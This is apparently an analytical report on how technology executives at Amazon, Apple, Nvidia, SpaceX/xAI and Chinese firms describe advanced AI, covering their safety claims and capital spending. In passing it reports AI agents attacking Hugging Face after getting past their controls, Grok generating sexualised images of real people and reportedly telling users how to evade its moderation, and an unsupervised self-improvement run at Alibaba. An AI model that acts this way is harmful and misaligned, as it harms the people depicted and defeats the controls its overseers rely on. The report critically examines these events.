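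In December 2025 Jassy announced that Prasad was leaving. Jassy moved "the team we've called 'AGI'" into a new organisation that also covers chips and quantum computing. Peter DeSantis, a cloud executive with 27 years at Amazon, was put in charge of it, and Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher, took over the group that builds the base model. Six months later DeSantis admitted that Amazon's models "haven't been at the frontier" and said he hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

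In July 2026 Amazon laid off staff in the AGI organisation and closed the AGI Lab. According to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*, it also stopped developing most of its flagship Nova models and moved resources to Abbeel's group. A spokesperson said the job cuts reflected a focus on "the initiatives that matter most for customers", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*.

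Abbeel's group was working towards a new flagship model. In December 2026 Amazon announced Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters for software engineering and long tasks. DeSantis said it beat the open models in Amazon's internal tests but fell short of the latest closed ones, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). MarketBeat, an investor site, gives his title as senior vice-president of "foundational AI", custom silicon and quantum computing, but a year earlier Amazon's website called him its leader for "AGI, chips, and quantum computing".

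Amazon used "AGI" mostly as the name of a department. It closed the lab but has concentrated its effort on a single large model, so the closure doesn't prove that it has given up on very capable AI. But Jassy's phrase "the team we've called 'AGI'" suggests that he wasn't attached to the name, and he gives no test in his published letters or memos for when the team had succeeded.

### Why Amazon can afford to trail

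Amazon can profit from the success of other companies' models both as an investor and as a cloud provider. According to El Cronista's *Llegó tarde a la IA y ahora apuesta miles de millones*, it has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, has an option to invest $20 billion more, and plans to take a stake in OpenAI. Both labs also buy computing from AWS. OpenAI has committed to spend more than $100 billion, according to Jassy's April letter, and Platformer describes AWS as Anthropic's primary training partner.

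Releasing Ergo's weights fits this business. If good models are cheap, customers can spend more on the computers that run them, including those with Amazon's Trainium chips. The release also gives customers an alternative to the Chinese open models that AWS already hosts. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, as saying the model "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone".

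Garman uses the same product language for safety. In a blog post on 23 November 2026, he wrote that trust comes from "engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them" (Bensinger, 2026, *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*). He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which nobody uses as the main protection. He also said that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'*). Suppose a clerk can read customer records and issue refunds of up to $500. The clerk's agent might read only the record in question and refund up to $50, however capable the model is.

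This approach is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that the limits on an AI's power lie largely outside it. Its advantage is that a company can set a refund limit without first solving alignment. Its weakness is that the controls are also software. Jassy says that AI models now find large numbers of flaws that people had missed, and a sufficiently capable agent could find one in the system that confines it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had got past similar controls.

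About a week after the post, AWS launched Greenlight, which enforces rules on agents from outside the software they run in, and a second service that gives each agent its own verifiable identity. Garman's advice may be right, but it also describes services AWS was about to sell. According to *Get the foundation right* (Moore, 2026), Garman wants companies to be bold in deploying AI, which would also bring AWS more business.

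### Apple and private AI

Apple introduced its AI features in June 2024 under the name Apple Intelligence. Tim Cook called them "personal intelligence", and the company's slogan was "AI for the rest of us". The features rewrite messages, summarise notifications and search photos. Apple uses "personal" to describe a phone that can draw on its owner's calendar while keeping it private, whereas Zuckerberg uses the word to describe a superintelligent agent that pursues its owner's goals.

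The iPhone handles simple requests itself and sends harder ones to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers built to process requests without storing them or letting Apple's staff read them. Apple publishes the servers' software so that outside researchers can check that they work this way. This is a strong privacy design. Running features on the phone also gives people a reason to buy a new one, because older models lack the memory.

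Apple's own models weren't good enough for the improved Siri assistant it had promised, and it delayed the release in March 2025. In December it announced that John Giannandrea, its head of AI, would retire, and hired Amar Subramanya, who had worked at Google and Microsoft, to run its model research. On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They said Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute.

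Neither company published the price, but Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. According to court documents, Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari. If the reported price is right, Apple could get one of the world's best models for a twentieth of that. A company that expected the best model to control everything else would be taking a large risk by renting one from a competitor, so Apple evidently expected its devices and its access to customers to keep their value.

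Apple's executives have sounded less calm about AI in other settings. Bloomberg reported that in August 2025 Cook told employees the AI revolution was "as big or bigger" than the internet, smartphones, cloud computing and apps. Three months earlier Eddy Cue, Apple's services chief, testified in the Google search case that "you may not need an iPhone 10 years from now". Cue had a motive to stress how fast the market was changing, since the court was deciding whether Google could keep paying Apple. Even so, his testimony is hard to reconcile with describing AI as just another feature of the phone.

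### "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple's best-known contribution to the debate about advanced AI is a research paper. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers suspected that models had seen many standard mathematics problems in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time:

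- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. They added discs.
- Checker Jumping: swap two rows of coloured pieces by sliding and jumping. They added pieces.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of people over a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. They added pairs.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a target pattern. They added blocks.

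A program checked every move the models made in the puzzles. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and used less computing. At medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain point, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the best models were almost perfect with a few discs but failed completely by about ten. They also wrote shorter chains of thought as they approached the collapse, even though they had room for longer ones. Giving them the algorithm for the puzzle did not help much.

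The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven discs need 127 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author, Alex Lawsen objected that models were running out of space to write down the moves. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution instead, several models solved the fifteen-disc version. He also pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution when the boat holds three people.

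Lawsen later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but its point about River Crossing is correct. The objection about space is only partly right. At roughly ten tokens (word fragments) per move, fifteen discs would need over 300,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000, but ten discs would need only about 10,000. Neither objection explains why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make 31 correct moves with five discs but failed the three-pair River Crossing, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of that puzzle in training.

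Accuracy could also collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, it solves the puzzle in 88% of attempts with seven discs, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. Accuracy falls steeply even though the model is equally reliable at every step. This can't explain the shorter chains of thought, but it means that a collapse in the share of puzzles solved is weak evidence that a model has stopped reasoning.

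Later experiments had mixed results. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) found that models still had trouble at around eight discs, even when they were allowed to solve the tower in stages, but could solve solvable versions of River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had completed all 1,048,575 moves of a twenty-disc tower without a mistake. They gave a small model one move at a time, told it the strategy, and had several copies vote on each answer. The result shows that the whole system can succeed, but not that a single model could plan the solution alone. Since companies sell systems, the failure of one unaided model in early 2025 is weak evidence of what they can offer now.

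Some readers took the paper as Apple's excuse for lagging behind, since it appeared days before the company's annual developer conference. But researchers wrote it, and the first author did the work as an intern, so it isn't a corporate position. Apple's choice of a more capable model from Google seven months later also suggests that the paper didn't represent the company's view.

### Huang's definitions of AGI

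Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long said that when AGI arrives depends on how it is defined. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in November 2023, he said that a computer might be "fairly competitive" with people on tests of intelligence within five years. In March 2024 he repeated the five-year estimate and described the standard in more detail. The tests might include a bar exam, logic problems and a pre-medical exam, and the software might have to score 8% better than most people. A model could meet that standard without being able to run a household or keep a job.

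In March 2026 the podcast host Lex Fridman suggested to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that an AI would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it could start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied. He said the company wouldn't have to last, since an agent might make a simple app that became wildly popular for a while and then disappeared. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

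Huang's claim is much weaker than the headline. An agent could make a lot of money from a viral app without showing that it can do most of what people do, and Huang had excluded the long, difficult work of building a large company. His answer supports Nadella's complaint about declarations of AGI more than it supports the claim that AGI has arrived.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, usually describes AI as infrastructure. He calls data centres "AI factories" that turn electricity into tokens, and at Davos in January 2026 he compared the industry to a five-layer cake of energy, chips, cloud infrastructure, models and applications. He called the construction under way the largest infrastructure build-out in human history. In this picture, every layer above the chips creates demand for them. Nvidia also creates demand for its chips by giving away its own Nemotron models, which developers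 generally run on Nvidia hardware.

On the No Priors podcast in January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that well-respected people had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative", and complained that it discouraged the investment that would make AI safer. He also dismissed "God AI", a single system that understands everything, as too remote to plan around. Safety research does need money, but more investment also pays for more capable models, and he gave no reason to think that safety would improve faster than capability. A system also wouldn't need to understand everything to be dangerous, since being very good at hacking would be enough.

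Even so, Nvidia, unlike Amazon and Apple, signed the White House accord on "super intelligence" in September 2026. The accord was voluntary and would require little of a chip supplier, so the signature is weak evidence that Huang has changed his mind.

### Does the supply chain explain the language?

Companies that sell chips, cloud services and devices may prefer to describe AI as an ordinary product because they profit whoever builds the best model. Jassy's view fits this explanation well, since he expects several winners, and Amazon owns stakes in two rival labs and rents computers to both. Apple fits too, because it could switch to Google's models and still sell its phones. Huang's description of AI as a five-layer cake also fits.

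Owning an ambitious AI lab seems to influence how a company talks about advanced AI more than selling infrastructure does. Google sells cloud services, phones and its own AI chips, yet Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, talks about AGI more than almost anyone. Microsoft has one of the largest clouds and a new team named after superintelligence, and the timing of that team also suggests that the lab matters more. Amazon is a counterexample, because it had a lab named after AGI while its CEO, Andy Jassy, continued to write about customers.

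The premise is also only roughly true. Nvidia earns less if the winning lab trains on Google's chips or Amazon's Trainium. Amazon would gain little if Gemini beat both Claude and ChatGPT. Apple could lose a lot if people came to prefer a different device, as Cue suggested.

The hypothesis works better if it separates how much AI will change from how dangerous it is. A chip or cloud supplier wants customers to believe that AI will change everything, because they will then buy more computing power. It has much less reason to want governments to believe that AI might escape human control, because they might limit what customers can build. Jassy's comparison with electricity, Huang's description of a record-breaking build-out and both men's impatience with talk of extinction fit this version. Labs that hope to sell safety as well as capability have more reason to discuss both AI's impact and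 its dangers.

Garman is an awkward case even for this version. In the post where he warned that hype about AI safety distracts leaders, he also said that responsible engineering might include halting production of new models, even while competitors release theirs without proper testing. AWS would lose business if its largest customers took that advice.

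## How do SpaceX and the large Chinese companies describe advanced AI?

Like Amazon, SpaceX rents computers to rival AI labs. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has warned since 2014 that AI could destroy humanity, while Jassy and Huang are impatient with talk of extinction. Musk has also been building AI at xAI since 2023, so his record is a useful test of whether a leader who fears catastrophe runs a more careful lab. The leaders of China's large technology groups rarely discuss catastrophe in public, but one of them, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, has described a three-stage route to superintelligence.

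### Musk's odds and his case for building anyway

In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, and said the likely benefits still outweighed the danger. The same month he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025 and smarter than everyone combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026 he moved the first date to 2026 or 2027 and the second to 2030 or 2031. Musk's forecast for AGI has stayed a year or so away, while Hassabis's has moved closer over time.

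Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the pause letter he signed came out in March 2023. xAI had no model at the time, so a pause would have given it a chance to catch up. This does not prove bad faith, since Musk could have wanted everyone to pause and still prepared in case nobody did. His support for California's SB 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence of sincerity. The bill, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, and xAI was on its way to becoming one of those developers.

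When Musk introduced xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build it well. He wanted a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He reasoned that such a system would keep humanity alive because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. But an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as biologists sometimes harm the mice they study.

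The rest of his case depends on xAI being safer than the labs it competes with. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without xAI, and that xAI has a one-in-ten chance of building the decisive system and would halve the risk if it did. Its entry would then lower the total risk to 19%. But if the extra competition also made every lab hurry and raised the starting risk to a little over 21%, the benefit would be gone. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a small increase in risk from rushing could cancel the benefit of adding one careful competitor.

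xAI began as a benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to consider the public interest as well as profit. CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status by May 2024. At the launch of its Grok 4 model in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. xAI had bought the social network X four months earlier, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026.

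### What went wrong with Grok

In May 2025 Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. It promised to review such changes before they took effect and to monitor Grok around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, restricted Grok's replies and apologised. The company said that for about 16 hours Grok had followed instructions not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, so it had imitated extremists. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, and the Polish government said it would ask the European Commission to investigate. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with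 xAI.

xAI did not need to solve alignment to prevent this. A few hours of testing against hostile posts would probably have exposed the problem, and the company had just promised tighter control over exactly this kind of change.

The second failure did much more harm. At the end of December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or roughly three a second, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The totals are approximate because the group extrapolated from a sample, but they would still be very large even if the error were large. Virginia cites the estimate in a lawsuit described in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States* (2026).

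xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office said merely turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. About a week later X said it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop, and Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened formal investigations.

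Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and its affiliates on 23 November 2026. Oregon alleges that more than 90% of xAI's reports of suspected child exploitation were at first useless to investigators because they lacked basic details such as a location. Virginia claims that Grok sometimes told users how to get around its own moderation. New Mexico followed on 1 December with an 83-page complaint that also names Musk personally and alleges that the companies ignored years of warnings, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

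Courts have not yet tested these claims. The company answered the November suits by restating its zero-tolerance policy on child exploitation. It said automated classifiers now screen prompts and images, and that it continually tests its protections.

The Grok failures are fairly strong evidence that in 2025 and early 2026 xAI lacked basic safety routines, such as testing a change before release and giving somebody the power to stop it. Preventing offensive output and preventing catastrophic misuse both depend on these routines. The failures are weak evidence about what Musk fears, since his defenders could argue that none of them concerns extinction. He regards many rules on AI content as censorship, so he might consistently be relaxed about offensive output but strict about a model that could help design a pathogen.

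### How much safety work is left?

CNN reported in January 2026 that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the image scandal. Virginia and Oregon allege that the group testing Grok's safeguards shrank to two or three people. By February, six of xAI's twelve founding members had left, including Igor Babuschkin, who departed in 2025 to start an investment firm that also backs safety research. People leave start-ups for many reasons, including mergers that make their shares valuable, so the founders' departures are weaker evidence of xAI's approach to safety than the size of the testing team.

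In June, a former xAI engineer who now runs an AI safety think tank sued over his dismissal, claiming the company fired him for raising safety concerns (Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, 2026). Mullick (2026) reports in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* that his concerns covered AI risk in general as well as Grok. This is one employee's complaint, which isn't enough to establish how xAI treats dissent.

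However, xAI has published a safety framework, and in September Musk endorsed Dario Amodei's call to pace frontier AI. SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with safety upgrades the same month (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). The states' figures on reported abuse run only to June, so they cannot show whether the upgrades helped.

SpaceX now calls its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence, but the *New York Times* reported in November 2026 that Musk had renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" that August. He told staff to put revenue per chip ahead of benchmark scores, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for a reported $3.1 billion a month and to Google for somewhat less than a third of that. In November it disbanded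 the 60-person team behind Grok's image generator, reportedly as part of a wider retreat from side projects, so this was probably not a safety measure.

This weakens Musk's original reason for building AI. If xAI cannot compete at the frontier, it cannot be the careful lab that develops advanced AI first, and the computers it rents out help other labs move faster. Even if Musk trusts Anthropic to be the careful lab, he could have supported it without founding xAI.

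On the evidence up to December 2026, Musk's warnings have not made his company noticeably more careful than its rivals, and it was less careful than most in handling Grok. Because this is a single company with an unusual owner, its example is weak evidence of whether such warnings change behaviour elsewhere.

### Alibaba's three stages

At Alibaba's annual cloud conference in Hangzhou on 24 September 2025, Eddie Wu said that AGI appeared inevitable and was only the beginning (full English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, 2025). A year earlier, he had told the same conference that the world was still in the early stages of an AGI transformation (Alibaba Cloud, 2024). According to ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted artificial superintelligence before Wu's 2025 speech, and the industry's usual rhetoric was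 "cautious, instrumentalist".

In Wu's first stage, the "emergence of intelligence", models learn from humans. The internet had put most of the world's written knowledge in digital form, and models trained on it learned to converse, answer questions and reason in several steps.

In the second stage, "autonomous action", AI assists humans. People set the goal, and the model breaks it into smaller tasks and uses software or machines to carry them out. Wu placed 2025 in this stage. He thought the ability to write code mattered most, because an agent that can write its own tools is not limited to existing ones.

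The third stage is "self-iteration", when AI surpasses humans. Wu named two conditions for it. First, AI must learn from raw data about the physical world. A car company's chief executive plans next year's model from second-hand summaries, such as customer surveys and meetings. Wu argued that an AI with all the underlying data from the vehicles could design a much better car. Second, models must learn to improve themselves by building their own training systems, refining their data and upgrading their own architecture. Alexandr Wang at Meta doubts people could control this recursive self-improvement.

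Wu expects advanced AI to produce "super scientists" who solve problems in medicine, energy and climate. He asked how people would live alongside a more capable intelligence, and answered that Alibaba was optimistic. He did not discuss losing control of AI, but this doesn't show that he sees no danger, because a keynote to cloud customers is an unlikely place to raise it.

Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years to support the plan, and Wu promised more. He expected its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. The amounts are large, but Alibaba had announced the three-year budget seven months before the speech, and tenfold growth over ten years is about 26% a year. Computing power would grow faster than energy use as chips became more efficient, but a cloud company with ordinary ambitions might plan for similar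 growth.

The speech also suited Alibaba's business. Wu predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms would serve the world, and he intended Alibaba to run one. TechNode (2025) reported that he wanted Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, to become the Android of AI. Google gives Android away and earns money from what people do on it. Free Qwen models could similarly bring Alibaba cloud customers, as Ergo may for Amazon.

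### What Alibaba has claimed since

At the next conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu said that machine intelligence would change society more deeply than the Industrial Revolution had, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026). He estimated that machines now do less than 3% as much "thinking" as humanity and predicted that they would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much. He also said machines would end up "shouldering 99.9% of all Thinking", in the English wording of Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip* (2026).

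The last two figures are equivalent, because if machines do 1,000 units of thinking for every one that people do, their share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. To get there from 3%, machine thinking would have to grow more than 30,000-fold relative to human thinking. Press reports of the speech give no unit of measurement, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. Measured by words produced, a model that writes a million words to plan a holiday does more thinking than the family that books it, though its thinking may be no better. Wu compares machine thinking to engines, which he says already do 99.9% of physical work. People still decide where the engines go, but they might not be able to direct a superintelligence in the same way.

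Alibaba (2026) also claimed progress on the third stage, announcing that its Qwen3.8-Max model had run 33 cycles of self-improvement over a month of "fully automated" work. The model designed experiments, checked data and diagnosed errors, and its score on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of ability, rose from 40 to 45. In a separate trial, it spent more than 60 hours designing part of a chip and cut the design's area by 42%.

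If that is accurate, the model did work that skilled engineers are paid to do. But all the evidence comes from Alibaba, and accounts of the human role differ. 李 (2026), in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*, reports that people took no part, while Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) describes "limited human involvement". Alibaba credits the higher score to the automated training and other post-training techniques, so the model's own work may not account for the full five-point gain. A fair test would give a team of engineers the same model, the same computers and a month, then compare their results with the model's. A better test of Wu's third stage would be whether the improved model was also better at producing its own successor.

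In the same speech, Wu set a new target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. In November, within two months of the speech, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in third countries, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. 饶 (2026) reports in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (in Chinese) that Wu then told investors Alibaba might lower both its long-term computing target and its overall investment plan. He still expected spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

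A smaller target would therefore reflect a shortage of chips, and outsiders could infer very little from it about whether Wu still believes in superintelligence. Alibaba was already straining to pay for its plans. In the September quarter, its capital expenditure rose 60% from a year earlier to 50.5 billion yuan, and it spent 34.5 billion yuan more cash than it took in. The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth* adds that Alibaba's shares had fallen about 40% during the year. The part of Alibaba that builds the models and the Qwen app had revenue of 4.4 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 10.5 billion.

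In his quoted statement in the results that Alibaba (2026) published in November, Wu discusses revenue, commercialisation and customer demand but does not mention superintelligence. A change of audience can only partly explain this, because he had told analysts on an earnings call in February 2025 that AGI was Alibaba's foremost goal.

### Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and Huawei

Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, told shareholders in May 2023 that he had first thought of AI as a once-in-a-decade opportunity for the internet, then came to see it as something that happens once in centuries, like the invention of electricity. He concluded that in an industrial revolution, bringing out the light bulb a month early doesn't matter much in the long run. In 2026, Wu also called AI coding the light bulb of the new age, but he meant that the more important inventions were still to come and that Alibaba should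 build the power stations now.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, talks about AI mainly in terms of products and supply. Answering an analyst's question in November 2026, he said that the American rule "sets everyone back in China", called it "unfortunate" and conceded that Tencent's next model would take longer to train (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). In that answer, he did not say what he thinks the model after that might do.

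Baidu's Robin Li has been the most openly sceptical. In May 2024 he said AGI was more than ten years away, when others were saying two or five. That July he told a conference in Shanghai that foundation models, whether open or closed, were worthless without applications. Baidu had spent heavily on its own model, Ernie, and was losing ground to cheaper rivals, so he had reason to play down the value of models. Both remarks are more than two years old, and he may have changed his mind.

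Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* in June 2025 that AI might be humanity's last technological revolution, apart perhaps from nuclear fusion. Three months later, the company's *Intelligent World 2035* report named AGI as the most transformative force of the coming decade and predicted that the world's total computing power would grow 100,000-fold by 2035. Huawei sells chips, networks and cloud services, so, like Nvidia, it is also predicting enormous demand for its own products.

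ByteDance's view of advanced AI is the hardest to determine, because its founder, Zhang Yiming, seldom speaks in public, and neither he nor the chief executive has given a speech comparable to Wu's. The company runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. In early 2025 it also set up Seed Edge, a research programme for long-term work on AGI, which is evidence that it thinks AGI is worth researching. Its leaders' silence is not evidence of any particular view, since a private company with a politically sensitive app has many reasons to keep quiet.

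Employees below the top executives sometimes speak more freely. Richard Bian, who leads product operations for the Ling models at Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, calls AGI inevitable in ChinaTalk's *Why a Chinese AI Lab's Product Lead Thinks AGI is "Inevitable"*. He compares AI research to fifteenth-century voyages, when sailors didn't know what they would meet. In his view, the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face was bound to happen in some form, because "we're working on something human beings don't fully understand". He also considers it a sign of progress, like a ship striking land or a rock. Musk and Bian agree that nobody fully understands these systems. Bian expects engineers to find and fix the dangers one by one, which works only if people can recover from each failure.

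### How state policy rewards product language

In August 2025 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The plan sets adoption targets for AI devices and agents of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials throughout the country have to show progress towards these targets.

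Chinese companies have commercial and political reasons to describe AI as a practical tool. For example, if a provincial health department must report how many of its hospitals use AI, it will look for software that reads scans or drafts patient records, and it may have public money to spend. A supplier that presents its model as a tool for radiologists helps the department meet its target. Describing the model as a step towards machines surpassing humanity doesn't help with that, and might worry officials. Companies must also register chatbots with the internet regulator before offering them to the public, which is another reason not to describe them as dangerous. Talk of superintelligence could also attract unwelcome attention in Washington.

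World Trade Scanner's *China’s Lesson for the Artificial Super Intelligence Overtakes AI* (2025) reports critics' view that America's focus on reaching AGI first may lead it to neglect practical applications. The two countries do differ, but the contrast is easy to overstate. The Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI, and to its risks, in April 2023. Wu gave his superintelligence speech a month after the State Council published AI Plus, and his second stage, in which agents enter factories and offices, fits that plan very well. AI Plus makes it profitable for companies to talk about products, but it doesn't stop them from talking about superintelligence. Their talk about products is also poor evidence of what executives believe, because one who privately expected superintelligence would have much the same reasons to talk about AI in hospitals.

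### The safety commitments of December 2024

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to the government. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and the start-ups DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. They promised to set up safety teams, manage risks throughout a model's life, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and support research on the safety of frontier systems.

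The list resembles the commitments that sixteen companies had made at the AI summit in Seoul seven months earlier. Zhipu AI signed both sets, and xAI signed the Seoul one. The Seoul signatories also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The Chinese commitments did not require such a threshold, so a company could keep them and still release a model that its own testers thought dangerous, provided it had done the tests.

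Outsiders can check some of this, such as whether a company publishes test results with a new model and whether it describes the model's weaknesses or only its scores. Alibaba and DeepSeek release the weights of many models, so independent researchers can red-team those models more thoroughly than closed ones. Outsiders can't see whether a company's safety team has ever delayed a launch, how many people work on that team, or what the company tests before using a model internally. The alliance cannot fine anyone who breaks a promise.

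Alibaba's promise to manage risks throughout a model's life covers its month of automated self-improvement. An outsider would need to know three things to judge whether Alibaba kept that promise: what the model could access on the company's network during those 33 cycles, who was watching, and what would have made them stop the run.

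## Does the framing show in spending and in company filings?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined $720–740 billion of capital expenditure (capex) in 2026 on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The size of each company's budget does not correspond to what its leader says about AI. Amazon's Andy Jassy has the largest budget of the four, although he compares AI to electricity and rarely mentions superintelligence.

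### The budgets

All figures are in billions of dollars, for calendar years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78 | 128 | About 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | About 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| All four | About 245 | About 410 | 720–740 |

The four companies' combined spending has roughly tripled in two years. They measure spending slightly differently, but the differences are too small to affect this trend. Microsoft and Meta include some leased equipment, while Amazon reports cash spending minus incentives and the proceeds of sales. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, gives Amazon's total for 2025, and Rallies' *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall* (2026) gives Alphabet's.

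Apple spent about $13 billion in its financial year to September 2025. Its budget matches its description of AI more closely than any other company's does, since it presents AI as a feature of its devices and rents a leading model from Google. By contrast, since listing its shares in June, SpaceX has planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times* in Russian. The 2027 figure is more than any of the four larger companies plans to spend in 2026, although SpaceX already rents much of its computing power to rival labs.

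Ranking the companies by capex as a share of revenue comes closer to matching how ambitiously they talk about AI. In the third quarter of 2026, capex equalled 54% of revenue at Meta, 49% at Microsoft, 40% at Alphabet and 39% at Amazon. But Amazon's revenue includes a very large retail business. Fitzgerald puts the capex of its cloud division, AWS, at $51.1 billion for the quarter, more than the division's revenue of $46.0 billion. Amazon therefore invests about as heavily as the others, although it talks least about superintelligence.

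### What would $725 billion have to earn?

Suppose the four companies spend $725 billion in 2026, near the low end of their plans, and write it off evenly over five years. That costs them $145 billion a year in depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. Suppose also that they keep half of each extra dollar of revenue after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. They would then need $290 billion of extra revenue a year to break even ($145 billion ÷ 0.5).

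Investors want more than that. A 10% return on the equipment's average value, which is half its original price, would add about $36 billion a year and raise the revenue needed to roughly $360 billion.

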